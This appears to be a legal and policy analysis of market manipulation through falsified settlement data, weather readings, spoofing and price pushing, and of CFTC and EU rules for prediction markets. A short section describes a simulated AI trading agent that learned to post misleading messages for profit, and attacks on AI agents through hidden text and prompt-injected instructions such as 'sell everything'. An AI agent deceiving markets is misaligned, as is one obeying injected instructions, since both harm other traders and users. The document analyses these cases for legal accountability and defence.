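The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, swaps and sales of commodities. The SEC enforces separate laws on company shares and other securities. The fraud, computer and satellite offences do not depend on the type of contract.

| Offence | What the accused did | State of mind | Must a price have moved? | Longest usual prison term |
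|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation (CFTC Rule 180.2) | Pushed the price of a commodity, future or swap | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Yes, unless the charge is attempt | 10 years |
| Deception in commodity trading (CFTC Rule 180.1) | Used a deceptive scheme or false statement in connection with such a contract | Recklessness in a civil case, wilfulness for a crime | No | 10 years |
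| False crop or market report | Delivered a false report or caused its delivery | Recklessness in a civil case, knowledge for a crime | No, but the information must tend to affect a price | 10 years |
| Order spoofing | Placed an order to buy or sell | Intent to cancel it before it traded | No | 10 years |
| Securities fraud (SEC Rule 10b-5) | Deceived others in connection with trading in a security | Recklessness in most civil cases, wilfulness for a crime | No | 20 years |
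| Wire fraud | Schemed to get money or property by a material falsehood, using interstate or international communications | Intent to defraud | No | 20 years |
| Computer damage | Sent code, commands or information that damaged a computer or its data | Intent to cause damage without permission | No | 10 years |
| Satellite interference | Interfered with a weather or communications satellite, or hindered a satellite transmission | Intent or malice | No | 10 years |
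| False weather report | Published a fake forecast or warning as the government's | Knowledge | No | 90 days |

Price manipulation is the hardest of these to prove. Courts normally ask whether the accused could influence the price, specifically intended to make it artificial, and caused it to be artificial. An artificial price is one that does not reflect the ordinary forces of supply and demand, and experts for each side can argue for years over whether a price fits that definition. In 2010 Congress made the CFTC's job easier by adding a wider ban on deceptive devices, which the agency implemented through Rule 180.1. The rule copies much of the SEC's older Rule 10b-5 and doesn't require an effect on the price.

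The ban on false reports in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* fits falsified data best. It covers reports about "crop or market information or conditions" that affect or tend to affect a commodity's price. It applies both to people who send a false report and to people who cause one to be sent, so it could apply to someone who heats a thermometer that then transmits its own readings. A narrow exception covers people who pass false information to a price reporting service by mistake and in good faith. No court is known to have decided whether a temperature reading counts as a report of this kind.

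Energy traders have faced prosecution for something similar. In the early 2000s, several American traders reported invented natural gas deals to newsletters whose price indexes were used to set payments under many gas contracts. A jury convicted Michelle Valencia, a former trader at the energy company Dynegy, of wire fraud, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010.

For each act of manipulation, the CFTC can impose a civil penalty of $1 million or three times the gain, whichever is greater, before adjustments for inflation. It can also order restitution and ban the person from trading. The threefold penalty is larger when the gain exceeds about $333,000. A manipulator who had to pay that penalty and give back the gain would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught were above 25%. The threshold was 47% for the Colorado farmers and 74% for the Emulex hoaxer, so the law allows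 stronger deterrence than courts achieved in those cases.

The U.S. Code's *False weather reports* (2020) applies only to counterfeit forecasts or warnings presented as coming from a government service. It does not cover tampering with a government thermometer, because the service then publishes a real report with a wrong number in it. Section 2072 of the Code, on false crop reports, applies only to government employees who compile or issue crop reports.

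### How prosecutors have proved order spoofing

Honest traders routinely and legally cancel orders, but placing an order while already intending to cancel it is illegal. Knowingly violating this ban is a felony under the U.S. Code.

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, the first person to stand trial under the ban. He had made about $1.4 million in 2011 using programs that placed large orders on one side of the market, traded a small order on the other side, and cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. To prove his intent, prosecutors showed that about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer also testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. A judge sentenced Coscia to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

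Prosecutors have also used wire fraud charges, which don't depend on the definition of spoofing. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, who traded precious metals at Deutsche Bank, argued that their orders could not be false statements because anyone could have accepted them while they were open. In 2022 an appeals court disagreed, accepting that placing an order implies that the trader wants it to be filled. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and government bonds, and two of its former metals traders later went to prison.

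This history suggests that the pattern of a program's orders can help prove what its owner intended. But the pattern would prove little in a market like Miot's simulation, where everyone cancelled unfilled orders every round, so a prosecutor there would need a witness or a written instruction.

Distance has been less of a problem in these cases. Navinder Sarao traded futures from his parents' house in west London, but American courts clearly had jurisdiction because his orders reached an exchange in Chicago. Britain extradited him to the United States in 2016. He pleaded guilty and received a year of home detention, partly because he cooperated.

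### European and British law

The EU's main law on manipulation is the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12 covers:

- trading, placing orders or any other behaviour that is likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level;
- behaviour that is likely to affect a price and involves deception;
- spreading false information, if the person knew or ought to have known it was false;
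- giving false inputs to a benchmark, if the person knew or ought to have known they were false, or otherwise manipulating the benchmark's calculation.

The false-signal rule has no stated intent requirement, so a regulator can act on the likely effect of someone's trading. The trader can still escape liability by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. It is also easier to prove that someone "ought to have known" than to meet the American standards. An individual can face a fine of €5 million or more. A separate directive requires member states to treat serious, intentional manipulation as a crime.

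The regulation covers conduct anywhere in the world, but in most cases only if the conduct concerns a financial instrument that trades on an EU market or one whose value is linked to such an instrument. The benchmark rule applies regardless of where the contract trades.

Wholesale electricity and gas come under a separate EU regulation, REMIT, with similar bans. Since the EU strengthened it in 2024, manipulation has included false inputs to a benchmark, and firms that use trading algorithms must have risk controls and notify their regulator. Under REMIT, someone who fed false wind data to a forecasting service to mislead power traders could be liable for giving false signals about supply, even without proof that the price of electricity changed. A company can be fined up to 15% of its annual turnover.

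When Britain left the EU, it kept its own versions of both regulations, which do not include the 2024 changes. It also has criminal offences of making misleading statements, creating misleading impressions and giving false information for certain benchmarks. These offences require knowledge, recklessness or intent, and carry up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors can charge a false takeover bid like Woolcott's under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies whether or not a financial instrument is involved.

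### Can a published temperature be a benchmark?

The Market Abuse Regulation defines a benchmark as a published figure that is regularly calculated by a formula or on the basis of asset prices, interest rates, "other values" or surveys, and that determines what a financial instrument pays or is worth. A daily high temperature is published regularly and determines what some contracts pay. EU law also lists cash-settled derivatives on "climatic variables" as financial instruments, so lawmakers clearly had weather contracts in mind when they wrote that list.

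A court might limit "other values" to economic values, because the phrase follows a series of financial examples. A daily high also involves hardly any calculation, since it is the largest of the day's readings. The EU's separate Benchmarks Regulation, which governs the firms that publish benchmarks, does not cover a single price or value used as a reference, for roughly this reason.

An index of heating degree days is the weather figure most likely to count as a benchmark, because it is plainly a formula and traders have used such indexes for decades. The index adds up the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature in a month fell below a base, 65°F in the United States, counting warmer days as zero. A single false reading therefore hardly changes it. No court appears to have ruled on whether either kind of weather figure is a benchmark.

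The British criminal offence is narrower, because it covers only benchmarks that the Treasury specifies. The first was LIBOR, an interest rate that banks set by estimating their own borrowing costs. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, for conspiring to rig such rates. The trial judges had told juries that an estimate influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine, and the court held that the juries should have decided this themselves. A falsified thermometer reading would be much easier to prosecute in this respect, because a reading isn't an opinion and investigators can compare it with those from other instruments.

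### A tampered weather station

The simplest charges against someone who heats a thermometer are unrelated to markets. Wilfully damaging US government property is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison if the damage exceeds $1,000, but a briefly warmed sensor may not be damaged. The US computer offence also fits poorly, because it involves sending code, commands or information to a computer, and warm air is none of these.

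French law seems to have no such gap. Hindering or distorting the working of an automated data processing system is a crime in France, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. According to Insurance Journal, Météo-France's complaint alleges this offence. Prosecutors using it would still have to identify the person at the thermometer, but they would not have to prove that this person made any money, that the Paris bets were financial instruments, or that a price was artificial.

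To charge a market offence, American prosecutors would first have to classify the contract. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, which brings them under its bans on deception and manipulation. But courts are still deciding whether they are swaps, in cases about state gambling laws that mostly involve sports bets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Exchanges have listed weather contracts under the CFTC's supervision since the 1990s, so the agency's case is stronger for a bet on temperature than for a bet on a football match.

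A false reading can make a contract that was worth half a cent pay $1. Because that price correctly reflects what the settlement source reported, a defendant could argue that it was not artificial. This argument does not apply to Rule 180.1 or wire fraud, which require a deception but not an artificial price.

It is unclear whether wire fraud covers a tamperer who deceives the weather service while other traders lose the money, because American appeals courts have disagreed about whether the person deceived must also be the one who loses. The case is clearer for a farmer who interferes with a rain gauge to collect on an insurance policy, because the false reading deceives the insurer that pays.

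Britain's Gambling Act 2005 fits weather betting unusually well, because its definition of cheating includes interfering with an event or process that people are betting on, whether or not the cheat wins anything. The maximum sentence is only two years. British prediction markets generally operate as betting businesses, partly because in 2019 the FCA banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing.

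### Altered satellite data

Falsifying satellite data almost always involves a crime before anyone makes a trade. In the United States, interfering with a weather satellite carries up to ten years in prison. Breaking into the systems that process its images is a computer crime under US law, which defines damage as any loss of integrity in data, so prosecutors would not need to prove that the alteration was large. This matters because the alterations in the GenCast experiments were mostly smaller than ordinary measurement error, and a defendant could reasonably dispute that any single number was false.

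A charge of market manipulation would be much harder to prove. If someone altered a forecast and the price of natural gas rose, the CFTC would have to separate the forecast's effect from everything else traders were reacting to in order to prove completed manipulation under Rule 180.2. It could instead charge an attempt, which requires only intent to manipulate the price and a step towards doing so. Manipulation is easier to prove under Article 12, which requires only a likely effect.

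It is often obvious that a ship is broadcasting a false position, but its owner usually wants to hide a cargo, not move the oil price. Read literally, the American ban on false reports doesn't require an intent to move a price, so an owner who knowingly broadcasts a false position for a loaded tanker might break it if the position counts as market information. That reading is untested and would make the ban very broad. Charging the owner under sanctions law would be simpler, but the owner may live in a country that will not extradite.

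### A price pushed at settlement

Someone who manipulates a settlement price by buying Bitcoin or oil makes real trades and falsifies no records, so a prosecutor has to show that they bought in order to move the price. Traders can offer innocent explanations, such as hedging, and they sometimes win.

The CFTC lost a case of this kind in 2018. It had accused Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, of manipulating a futures contract linked to interest rates by placing bids during the 15 minutes that determined the contract's daily settlement price. The judge found that DRW honestly thought the contract was worth more than its price and was willing to trade at its bids. The bids moved the settlement price in DRW's favour, but the CFTC had not proved that the price was artificial.

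Records of what traders said can decide a case. Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, paid $14 million in 2012 to settle CFTC claims that it had tried to move the prices of oil and fuel futures by trading heavily around the close. The agency's evidence included emails and recorded calls in which traders discussed their influence on prices.

For the five-minute Bitcoin contracts, Dai and colleagues' measurements would help prove that prices were artificial, because they show that the price partly reversed within seconds. They would be weaker evidence of any one person's intent. To show that, an investigator would need to link a Polymarket wallet to a Binance account and show that the same person bought Bitcoin just when it helped their bet. Binance could probably supply the account records if a regulator had the power to demand them.

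Jurisdiction is also difficult when the two trades happen in different places. The Commodity Exchange Act's swap provisions apply abroad only if the activity has a direct and significant connection with American commerce. In 2019 an appeals court dismissed private lawsuits by traders who had lost money on futures linked to Brent crude and alleged that oil companies had manipulated a North Sea price benchmark. The court found the conduct too foreign, although some of the plaintiffs had traded on an American exchange. Jurisdiction is easier for EU regulators to establish if a contract is linked to an EU market, because Article 12 also covers conduct outside the EU.

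Fraud charges involving prices have also become less predictable. Mark Johnson, a senior currency trader at HSBC, handled a 2011 deal in which a client would buy pounds at the 3 p.m. market price. Prosecutors accused him of buying pounds beforehand and driving up what the client paid, and a jury convicted him in 2017. In 2025 a federal appeals court voided the conviction, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). By then the Supreme Court had rejected the theory that depriving people of valuable information amounts to taking their property.

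The Supreme Court moved in the other direction that year in *Kousisis v. United States*. As the technology writer Molly White recounts, the Court held that using a material misstatement to trick someone into a contract can be fraud even if the victim doesn't end up poorer. The ruling helps prosecutors when a manipulator has lied, but pushing a price may not involve a lie.

### Mango Markets

The case of Avraham Eisenberg tests how far the law protects a program that relies on a manipulated price. Mango Markets was an automated cryptocurrency platform where users could borrow against assets they deposited, which the platform valued using market prices. In October 2022 Eisenberg traded with himself in contracts tied to MNGO, Mango's own token, and drove up the token's price on other exchanges. The platform then valued his position highly enough to let him withdraw about $110 million of other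 users' cryptocurrency. He publicly called this a legal trading strategy and later returned about $67 million.

In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for two reasons.

One reason was the location of the trial. American prosecutors must bring a case in a district where the accused committed an essential part of the crime, and Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the government relied on a vendor in Manhattan that had helped identify his trading for one of the exchanges, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw MNGO after seeing the false price. The judge ruled that neither connection was part of Eisenberg's own conduct. He vacated the two commodities convictions for this reason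 alone, so prosecutors could try Eisenberg again elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the decision was up to them.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud partly because Eisenberg had told the platform, Mango, nothing false. Mango itself calculated the value of his collateral from prices that buyers were really paying. This reasoning affects anyone who might trick a program. The judge also found no evidence that pressing a button labelled "borrow" committed a user to repay, since Mango had no terms of service.

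Conduct can be illegal even if a platform's code allows it. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that the judge treated the platform's rules as relevant only to conduct on that platform. He assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market. Polymarket's rules would therefore be a weak defense for a trader who pushes a price on Binance to win a bet on Polymarket.

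Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal, and DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their filing of 22 December 2025. They argue that borrowing implies an intent to repay, and that Mango's user guide set out interest and minimum collateral. They also compare Mango's code with the programs banks use to approve loans and brokers use to approve trades. People controlled the platform and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg. No ruling on the appeal appears to be public. Because the judge also found that New York was the wrong venue for that charge, prosecutors would need to win on both points to restore the verdict. Eisenberg is serving four years for an unrelated offence.

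The prosecutors' comparison is persuasive for programs in general, since someone who submits a false salary to an automated loan system has lied even if no employee reads the form. It is less persuasive for Eisenberg's collateral, because he submitted no false figure. On the judge's reasoning, a tampered thermometer would remain a strong basis for a fraud case because its reading is untrue, but a price that someone moved with real purchases would be a weaker one.

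### Fabricated news read by a program

A person who invents news to profit from a share price breaks SEC Rule 10b-5, as Mark Jakob did with his fake Emulex press release. The rule doesn't require the liar to trade, so a political hoaxer could break it too. The SEC would have to prove that the lie was deliberate or reckless and that it was connected to trading in securities. The ban on false market reports similarly covers false reports about a harvest or an oil shipment.

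These laws developed to protect people, but software sometimes reads things that people don't. Under American securities law, a false statement matters only if a reasonable investor would think it important. A fabricated headline would meet that test whether a person or an AI agent read it first. But an investor would see nothing unusual in the look-alike letters and hidden text that Rizvani and colleagues added to headlines. A prosecutor might have more success treating the whole scheme as a deceptive device, which Rule 10b-5 also covers.

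Prompt injection fits even less well, because an instruction such as "sell everything" is neither true nor false. The computer offence might apply if the attacker has no permission to give the agent instructions, but it is unclear whether a sentence in a public post can count as unauthorised damage to the computer that reads it. British law is clearer on false statements, because under the Fraud Act 2006 a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds without human involvement.

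In the closest American test, prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking $25 million in cryptocurrency in 12 seconds by luring trading bots on the Ethereum network into transactions and then exploiting a software flaw. The jury deadlocked in November 2025. At a later hearing, the lawyers and the judge discussed whether the lure amounted to a promise, and the defence cited Eisenberg's acquittal, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. The judge has since acquitted both brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The decision does not bind other courts, but prosecutors have now lost two prominent cases in which the immediate target was a program.

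Intent is harder to prove against people who repeat a false story. Reporters found no evidence that whoever posted the tariff rumour in April 2025 knew it was false, and an honest mistake would not meet the American standards for intent. In Europe, a person who repeats a rumour could face liability if they should have known it was false. Journalists have more protection, unless they profit from the false report or mean to mislead the market.

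### Who answers for an AI agent?

An AI agent cannot go to prison or pay a fine, so the people and firms around it are held responsible. If a person tells an agent to publish false news or place orders it will cancel, the agent is a tool, like Coscia's programs. Woolcott used ChatGPT to help with his fake takeover, and prosecutors charged him in the ordinary way.

The law is harder to apply when an agent finds manipulation profitable without being told to manipulate, like the simulated program that learned to post misleading messages. If the owner had told such a program only to make money, proving the specific intent required for price manipulation would be very difficult. Rule 180.1 might still apply if the owner had seen and ignored warning signs, because recklessness is enough in a civil case. The EU's false-signal rule would be easier to use, since it depends on the trading's likely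 effect on the market.

If an agent treats a false report as true and trades on it, its owner is usually a victim and has broken no rule by losing money. The owner could face more legal trouble if the agent also reposts the report. The academic agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed lacked thorough checks on the news they read. As such checks become common, a European regulator could more easily argue that an owner whose agent lacks them should have known the report was false.

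A programmer's liability depends mainly on what the programmer knew. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software that Sarao used for spoofing, and prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and aiding the spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. By analogy, a company that supplies a general AI model would probably be safe from a criminal charge unless it knew about a particular scheme and meant to help.

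Brokers and trading firms can also be liable for failing to control a program, even if nobody intended any harm. In 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The next year, Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges over inadequate controls. Such rules may be the most practical for autonomous agents, because a regulator can enforce them without proving intent.

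Regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI and would use its existing framework, which makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. A parliamentary committee criticised this approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA for guidance on how managers' responsibility applies to harm caused by AI. In December 2025 FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, warned firms that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and make decisions that are hard to trace. Hard-to-trace decisions would also complicate a prosecution, since the case against Coscia depended on a programmer who could explain what the program was for.

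## What must exchanges do to keep settlement data reliable?

A regulator can act against an exchange for listing a badly designed contract without proving that anyone meant to cheat. American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", so they should choose settlement sources that are hard to falsify. But each exchange judges for itself whether a contract meets this standard, and it can open trading the business day after it notifies the CFTC. The CFTC issued guidance and rules on prediction markets throughout 2026, but none of the binding rules covers how an exchange should choose a settlement source, such as a thermometer.

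### Core Principle 3

A prediction market that offers event contracts to the American public must register as a designated contract market, the legal term for a futures exchange. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, put total trading on registered prediction markets at over $25 billion in 2025. Registered exchanges must follow 23 core principles in the Commodity Exchange Act, including Core Principle 3, which bans easily manipulated contracts.

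In a March 2026 advisory on prediction markets, CFTC staff pointed exchanges to existing guidance called Appendix C, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). Under Appendix C, which covers contracts that settle in cash, an exchange should consider how the settlement figure is calculated and whether it is public, timely and widely accepted in the trade. If a private firm produces the figure, the exchange should check that the firm limits opportunities to manipulate it, for example by forbidding its employees to trade the contracts. The exchange should also try to arrange to share information with the firm so that either can spot suspicious behaviour.

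The guidance is mostly written for contracts that settle on a price. It treats a thin market as a warning sign because a few trades can move the price. A temperature contract has a similar weakness if its settlement figure depends on one instrument, and the daily high at a single airport is close to the extreme case.

After a contract is listed, Core Principle 4 requires the exchange to monitor trading in real time and prevent manipulation and disruption of the settlement process. If the contract settles on a price from another market, the regulations under this principle also require the exchange to be able to get information about its own traders' activity in that market. Such access would have helped with Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where Dai and colleagues could not connect the winning wallets to the late purchases on Binance. A registered exchange listing the same contracts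 would need a way to get information about its traders' activity on Binance. There is no similar requirement for contracts that settle on a thermometer reading, where the exchange would need to know who had been near the thermometer.

Core Principle 5 also requires exchanges to consider limiting how much one trader can hold. For cheap event contracts, limiting the number of contracts works much better than limiting the stake. The largest known winner in Paris paid about half a cent per contract, and at that price a $1,000 stake limit would still allow a payout of about $200,000. A limit of 5,000 contracts would have reduced that trader's gain from $21,398 to under $5,000.

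### How exchanges certify their own contracts

Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval before listing a new futures contract, and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress then removed both requirements. An exchange can still ask for approval, but the CFTC noted in 2024 that exchanges typically certify their own products. To do so, an exchange files the contract's terms, a short analysis of how it complies with the law and a statement certifying that it does.

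The number of filings has grown sharply. The Congressional Research Service reports that exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. These figures probably count types of contract, since one filing can cover a temperature contract that the exchange lists again every day.

The CFTC can later suspend a listing while it pursues an exchange for a false certification. A provision that Congress added in 2010, known as the special rule, also lets it prohibit event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest. The provision applies only to contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar that the CFTC has identified by regulation, so it doesn't cover a contract on tomorrow's high temperature in Chicago.

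### What the CFTC did in 2026

| Date | Document | Status | What it asks about settlement or manipulation | Does it cover temperature contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Staff advisory 26-08 | Guidance | Name the data sources and assess how well they resist manipulation | Yes |
| 12 March | Advance notice | 40 questions to the public | How the core principles should apply to prediction markets | Yes |
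| 10 June | Proposed rule on the special rule | Replaced by the final rule | Weak settlement terms or a particular risk of manipulation count against a contract | No |
| 23 November | Reporting rule | Binding from 29 January 2027 | Exchanges must collect data on traders' identities | Yes, if fully collateralised |
| 4 December | Final rule on the special rule | Binding 60 days after publication | Keeps the contract-by-contract review proposed in June | No |

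The most important document for weather contracts is the March advisory. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, a law firm's summary, lists what staff want in an exchange's filing. The filing should identify the specific data sources that will decide the contract, assess their "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance", and explain how the contract settles under different outcomes. According to another law firm, ZwillGen, staff strongly encouraged exchanges to use official league data or government reports, and not to leave the choice of sources until later.

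Much of the advisory is about sport. Staff were concerned about contracts whose outcome one person or a few people can decide, such as a bet on a referee's call. The same reasoning applies to a contract settled on a thermometer that one person can warm, although Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no such case. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* says the advisory creates no new obligations and largely repeats what staff had been telling exchanges informally.

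The June proposal dealt with the special rule. A 2011 regulation appeared to ban every contract involving war, gaming or the other listed activities. The CFTC proposed instead to judge each contract separately, asking first whether it involves a listed activity and then whether it is contrary to the public interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, factors that would count against a contract at the second step include a particular risk of manipulation and a lack of clear, objective criteria for settling it. Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* also lists the exchange's ability to monitor trading as a factor.

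These tests make sense for any contract, but under the proposal the CFTC would apply them only to contracts that pass the first step. Oddly, the clearest official list of settlement problems therefore wouldn't apply to the contracts whose settlement source someone has most plausibly tampered with. The list would apply to a bet like the one Polymarket settled from an altered map of the war in Ukraine, if a registered exchange listed it. Under the proposal, the CFTC would be "highly likely" to find that a contract involving war is against the public interest, but KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes that such a contract could trade before the CFTC decides.

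Final rule 9334-26, of 4 December, keeps the main structure of the proposal. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, describes the same two steps and narrow definition, under which a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. The final rule differs more from the 2011 regulation because it drops the automatic ban. On 3 December, the CFTC also proposed limits on advertising, paid influencers and credit card use on prediction markets, which would protect customers more than settlement data.

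#### Who is trading

The reporting rule of 23 November could do more to deter tampering. It covers certain fully collateralised event contracts, where each side pays its maximum possible loss in advance. Since 2017, exchanges had relied on staff assurances that the CFTC would not enforce its usual reporting rules for such contracts, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to report these contracts much like futures and collect data on who is trading.

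Identity data raises the chance of catching a manipulator, which is q in the earlier formula for when manipulation is profitable. Investigators in Paris started with anonymous account names, but on a registered American exchange they would start with a short list of named winners. That would be a far better start, though they would still have to connect one of those people to the thermometer, and a careful manipulator might have a friend place the bet.

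The CFTC has not yet adopted a binding rule on the March questions about manipulation and settlement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict and Those Who Do* notes that the June proposal addressed only those concerning the special rule.

### Do benchmark rules cover a weather station?

Financial regulators faced a similar problem in the LIBOR scandal. In 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national regulators, responded with 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They make one organisation, the administrator, responsible for each benchmark. If outsiders submit data, the administrator should have a code of conduct for them, check their submissions before publication and look for outliers afterwards. Data from real transactions should take priority over estimates.

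The EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, imposes similar duties. Data contributors must follow a code of conduct, and supervised contributors, such as banks, must also manage conflicts of interest and keep records. Administrators must report suspected manipulation to their regulator.

Checks like these would probably have caught the Paris jumps. When an airport reading is an outlier, the administrator should compare it with readings from nearby stations before anyone uses it. Bubblemaps made that comparison afterwards with public data.

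But the rules barely cover weather readings. The EU regulation excludes a single value used as a reference, such as a daily high. Météo-France isn't a contributor either, because contributing means supplying data that is not otherwise readily available, for the purpose of calculating a benchmark. The weather service publishes its readings for pilots and the public. IOSCO's definition also fits poorly because it assumes that a benchmark measures a market or an asset.

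An index of heating degree days has a better claim to be a benchmark. Since January 2026, however, the EU's compulsory rules have applied mainly to benchmarks used in roughly €50 billion or more of financial products, and weather indexes are used in far less. The rules also cover some commodity benchmarks and "climate" benchmarks, which are share indexes of companies with falling carbon emissions.

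European benchmark law regulates whoever produces the data used to settle a contract, while American law regulates the exchange that uses the data. Neither covers a weather service. That seems right, since the service never asked people to bet on its readings, but it means that no one is legally required to protect a thermometer because contracts depend on it. An exchange can list a contract based on a station it has never visited, and the weather service pays for any added security.

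### Moving to a different source

Polymarket's switch from Charles de Gaulle to Le Bourget moved the bets away from a station that someone had apparently reached, but the contracts still depended on one public instrument at one airport. If the motive was money, there was now the same reason to tamper with the instrument at Le Bourget.

Kalshi made a bigger change in August, when it agreed to settle weather contracts using data from The Weather Company. The company compares readings with nearby stations and model output, which should make a single warmed sensor much less likely to change the result. Many of its stations belong to members of the public, though, so the quality of the settlement figure depends heavily on the company's checks.

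The agreement also moved Kalshi's New York contract from a government report to a private source, five months after CFTC staff had recommended government reports as settlement sources. Kalshi named its new source in advance, as staff wanted, and staff did not rule out private ones. But anyone could look up the Weather Service's daily climate report for Central Park, and a figure that a private company has selected or adjusted is harder for outsiders to check. A trader who suspects an error needs to know which stations the company used, which it rejected and why.

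The guidance in Appendix C on private data firms is relevant here. The Weather Company's employees might see a settlement figure before traders do, so banning them from trading these contracts would be an obvious precaution. An agreement to share information would be another, because the company is better placed to notice unusual readings and Kalshi is better placed to notice suspicious bets.

#### Market odds in a weather app

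Under the agreement, The Weather Company's app and website also show Kalshi's probabilities to people who never bet. The CFTC's main argument for event contracts is that their prices contain useful information, and Crosier's results support this for temperatures in most large American cities. Showing the prices to more people could benefit the public.

Showing market odds in the app also creates a new way to mislead the public. Someone could buy enough contracts to change the displayed probability without tampering with any weather data. In a busy market such as New York's, other traders would probably correct the price quickly because they would profit from doing so. But the price of one of Kalshi's square-kilometre contracts might depend on only a few trades. The app could reduce this risk by showing odds only where trading is heavy, or by displaying the ordinary forecast next to them.

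The Weather Company now publishes forecasts, supplies the figures that settle bets on the weather and shows the public the odds on those bets. A mistake in its data could therefore affect all three, and a user who sees that the forecast and the odds agree might wrongly think this confirms the forecast.

### Platforms the rules don't reach

Core Principle 3 binds only exchanges registered with the CFTC. Polymarket paid $1.4 million in 2022 to settle CFTC charges that it had offered unregistered contracts, and stopped serving American customers. It bought a registered exchange in 2025 to return to the United States, but the Paris temperature bets and the five-minute Bitcoin contracts traded on its separate international platform. The Bitcoin contracts now settle on an average price, though no American rule required the change.

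Under the June proposal, the CFTC would consider whether banning a contract would push trading to less regulated markets overseas. This is a fair concern, since tampering is harder to investigate when bettors move to an anonymous platform, but exchanges could use the same argument against almost any ban.

France used its gambling law to block Polymarket. The law lets licensed companies offer online poker and online betting on sport and horse racing, but it has no licence for betting on the temperature. Polymarket stopped people in France from trading in late 2024, after the regulator, the ANJ, began examining it. The ANJ still ordered the block in July 2026 because the site was continuing to promote unlicensed gambling.

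Blocking Polymarket in France does little to protect the thermometer. People in other countries can still bet on French temperatures, and people in France can usually get around the block. The block did not require Polymarket to improve its settlement source or repay the losing traders, and the ANJ has no obvious power to order either. A French licence would require an exchange to verify its customers' identities, but no such licence exists. France could ask other countries to act against bets on its weather stations, but most have no rule against such bets.

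### Is self-certification too weak?

Established exchanges, which compete with prediction markets, complained in early 2026 that those markets had exploited a process for creating contracts without explicit approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The established exchanges use the same process. Consumer advocates at Public Citizen (2026) object mainly to contracts on elections and geopolitical events, because officials with inside information could exploit them.

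The criticism most relevant to settlement data is that an exchange decides whether its own source is reliable, even though it earns fees when people trade and others usually bear the loss from a false reading. The CFTC gets one business day to look at the filing. With about 1,600 new contracts in a year, staff would have to review more than six every working day.

Exchanges can reply that Congress deliberately chose this system, that certifying a contract falsely is an offence and that requiring a regulator to approve every contract would delay harmless ones. They also point to their own surveillance. In February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had fined and suspended an editor for a popular YouTube channel who had traded on contracts about the channel. The exchange could do this because it knew who its customers were. But that was insider trading, and the editor's job made the bets look suspicious.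 Someone who tampers with a thermometer may have no such visible connection to the contract.

CFTC chairman Michael Selig (2026) also told a congressional committee in April that the agency was upgrading its surveillance tools and would find anyone who manipulated its markets.

The known cases suggest that approval in advance would stop only some kinds of manipulation. A reviewer reading the terms of the five-minute Bitcoin contract could have seen that two single price readings decided the result. Self-certification doesn't have to produce weak designs, since CME also certifies its own products and its event contracts settle on averages. But the Colorado farmers defrauded a federal insurance programme whose terms the government had approved, and reviewing the paperwork would not have stopped anyone from interfering with a rain gauge.

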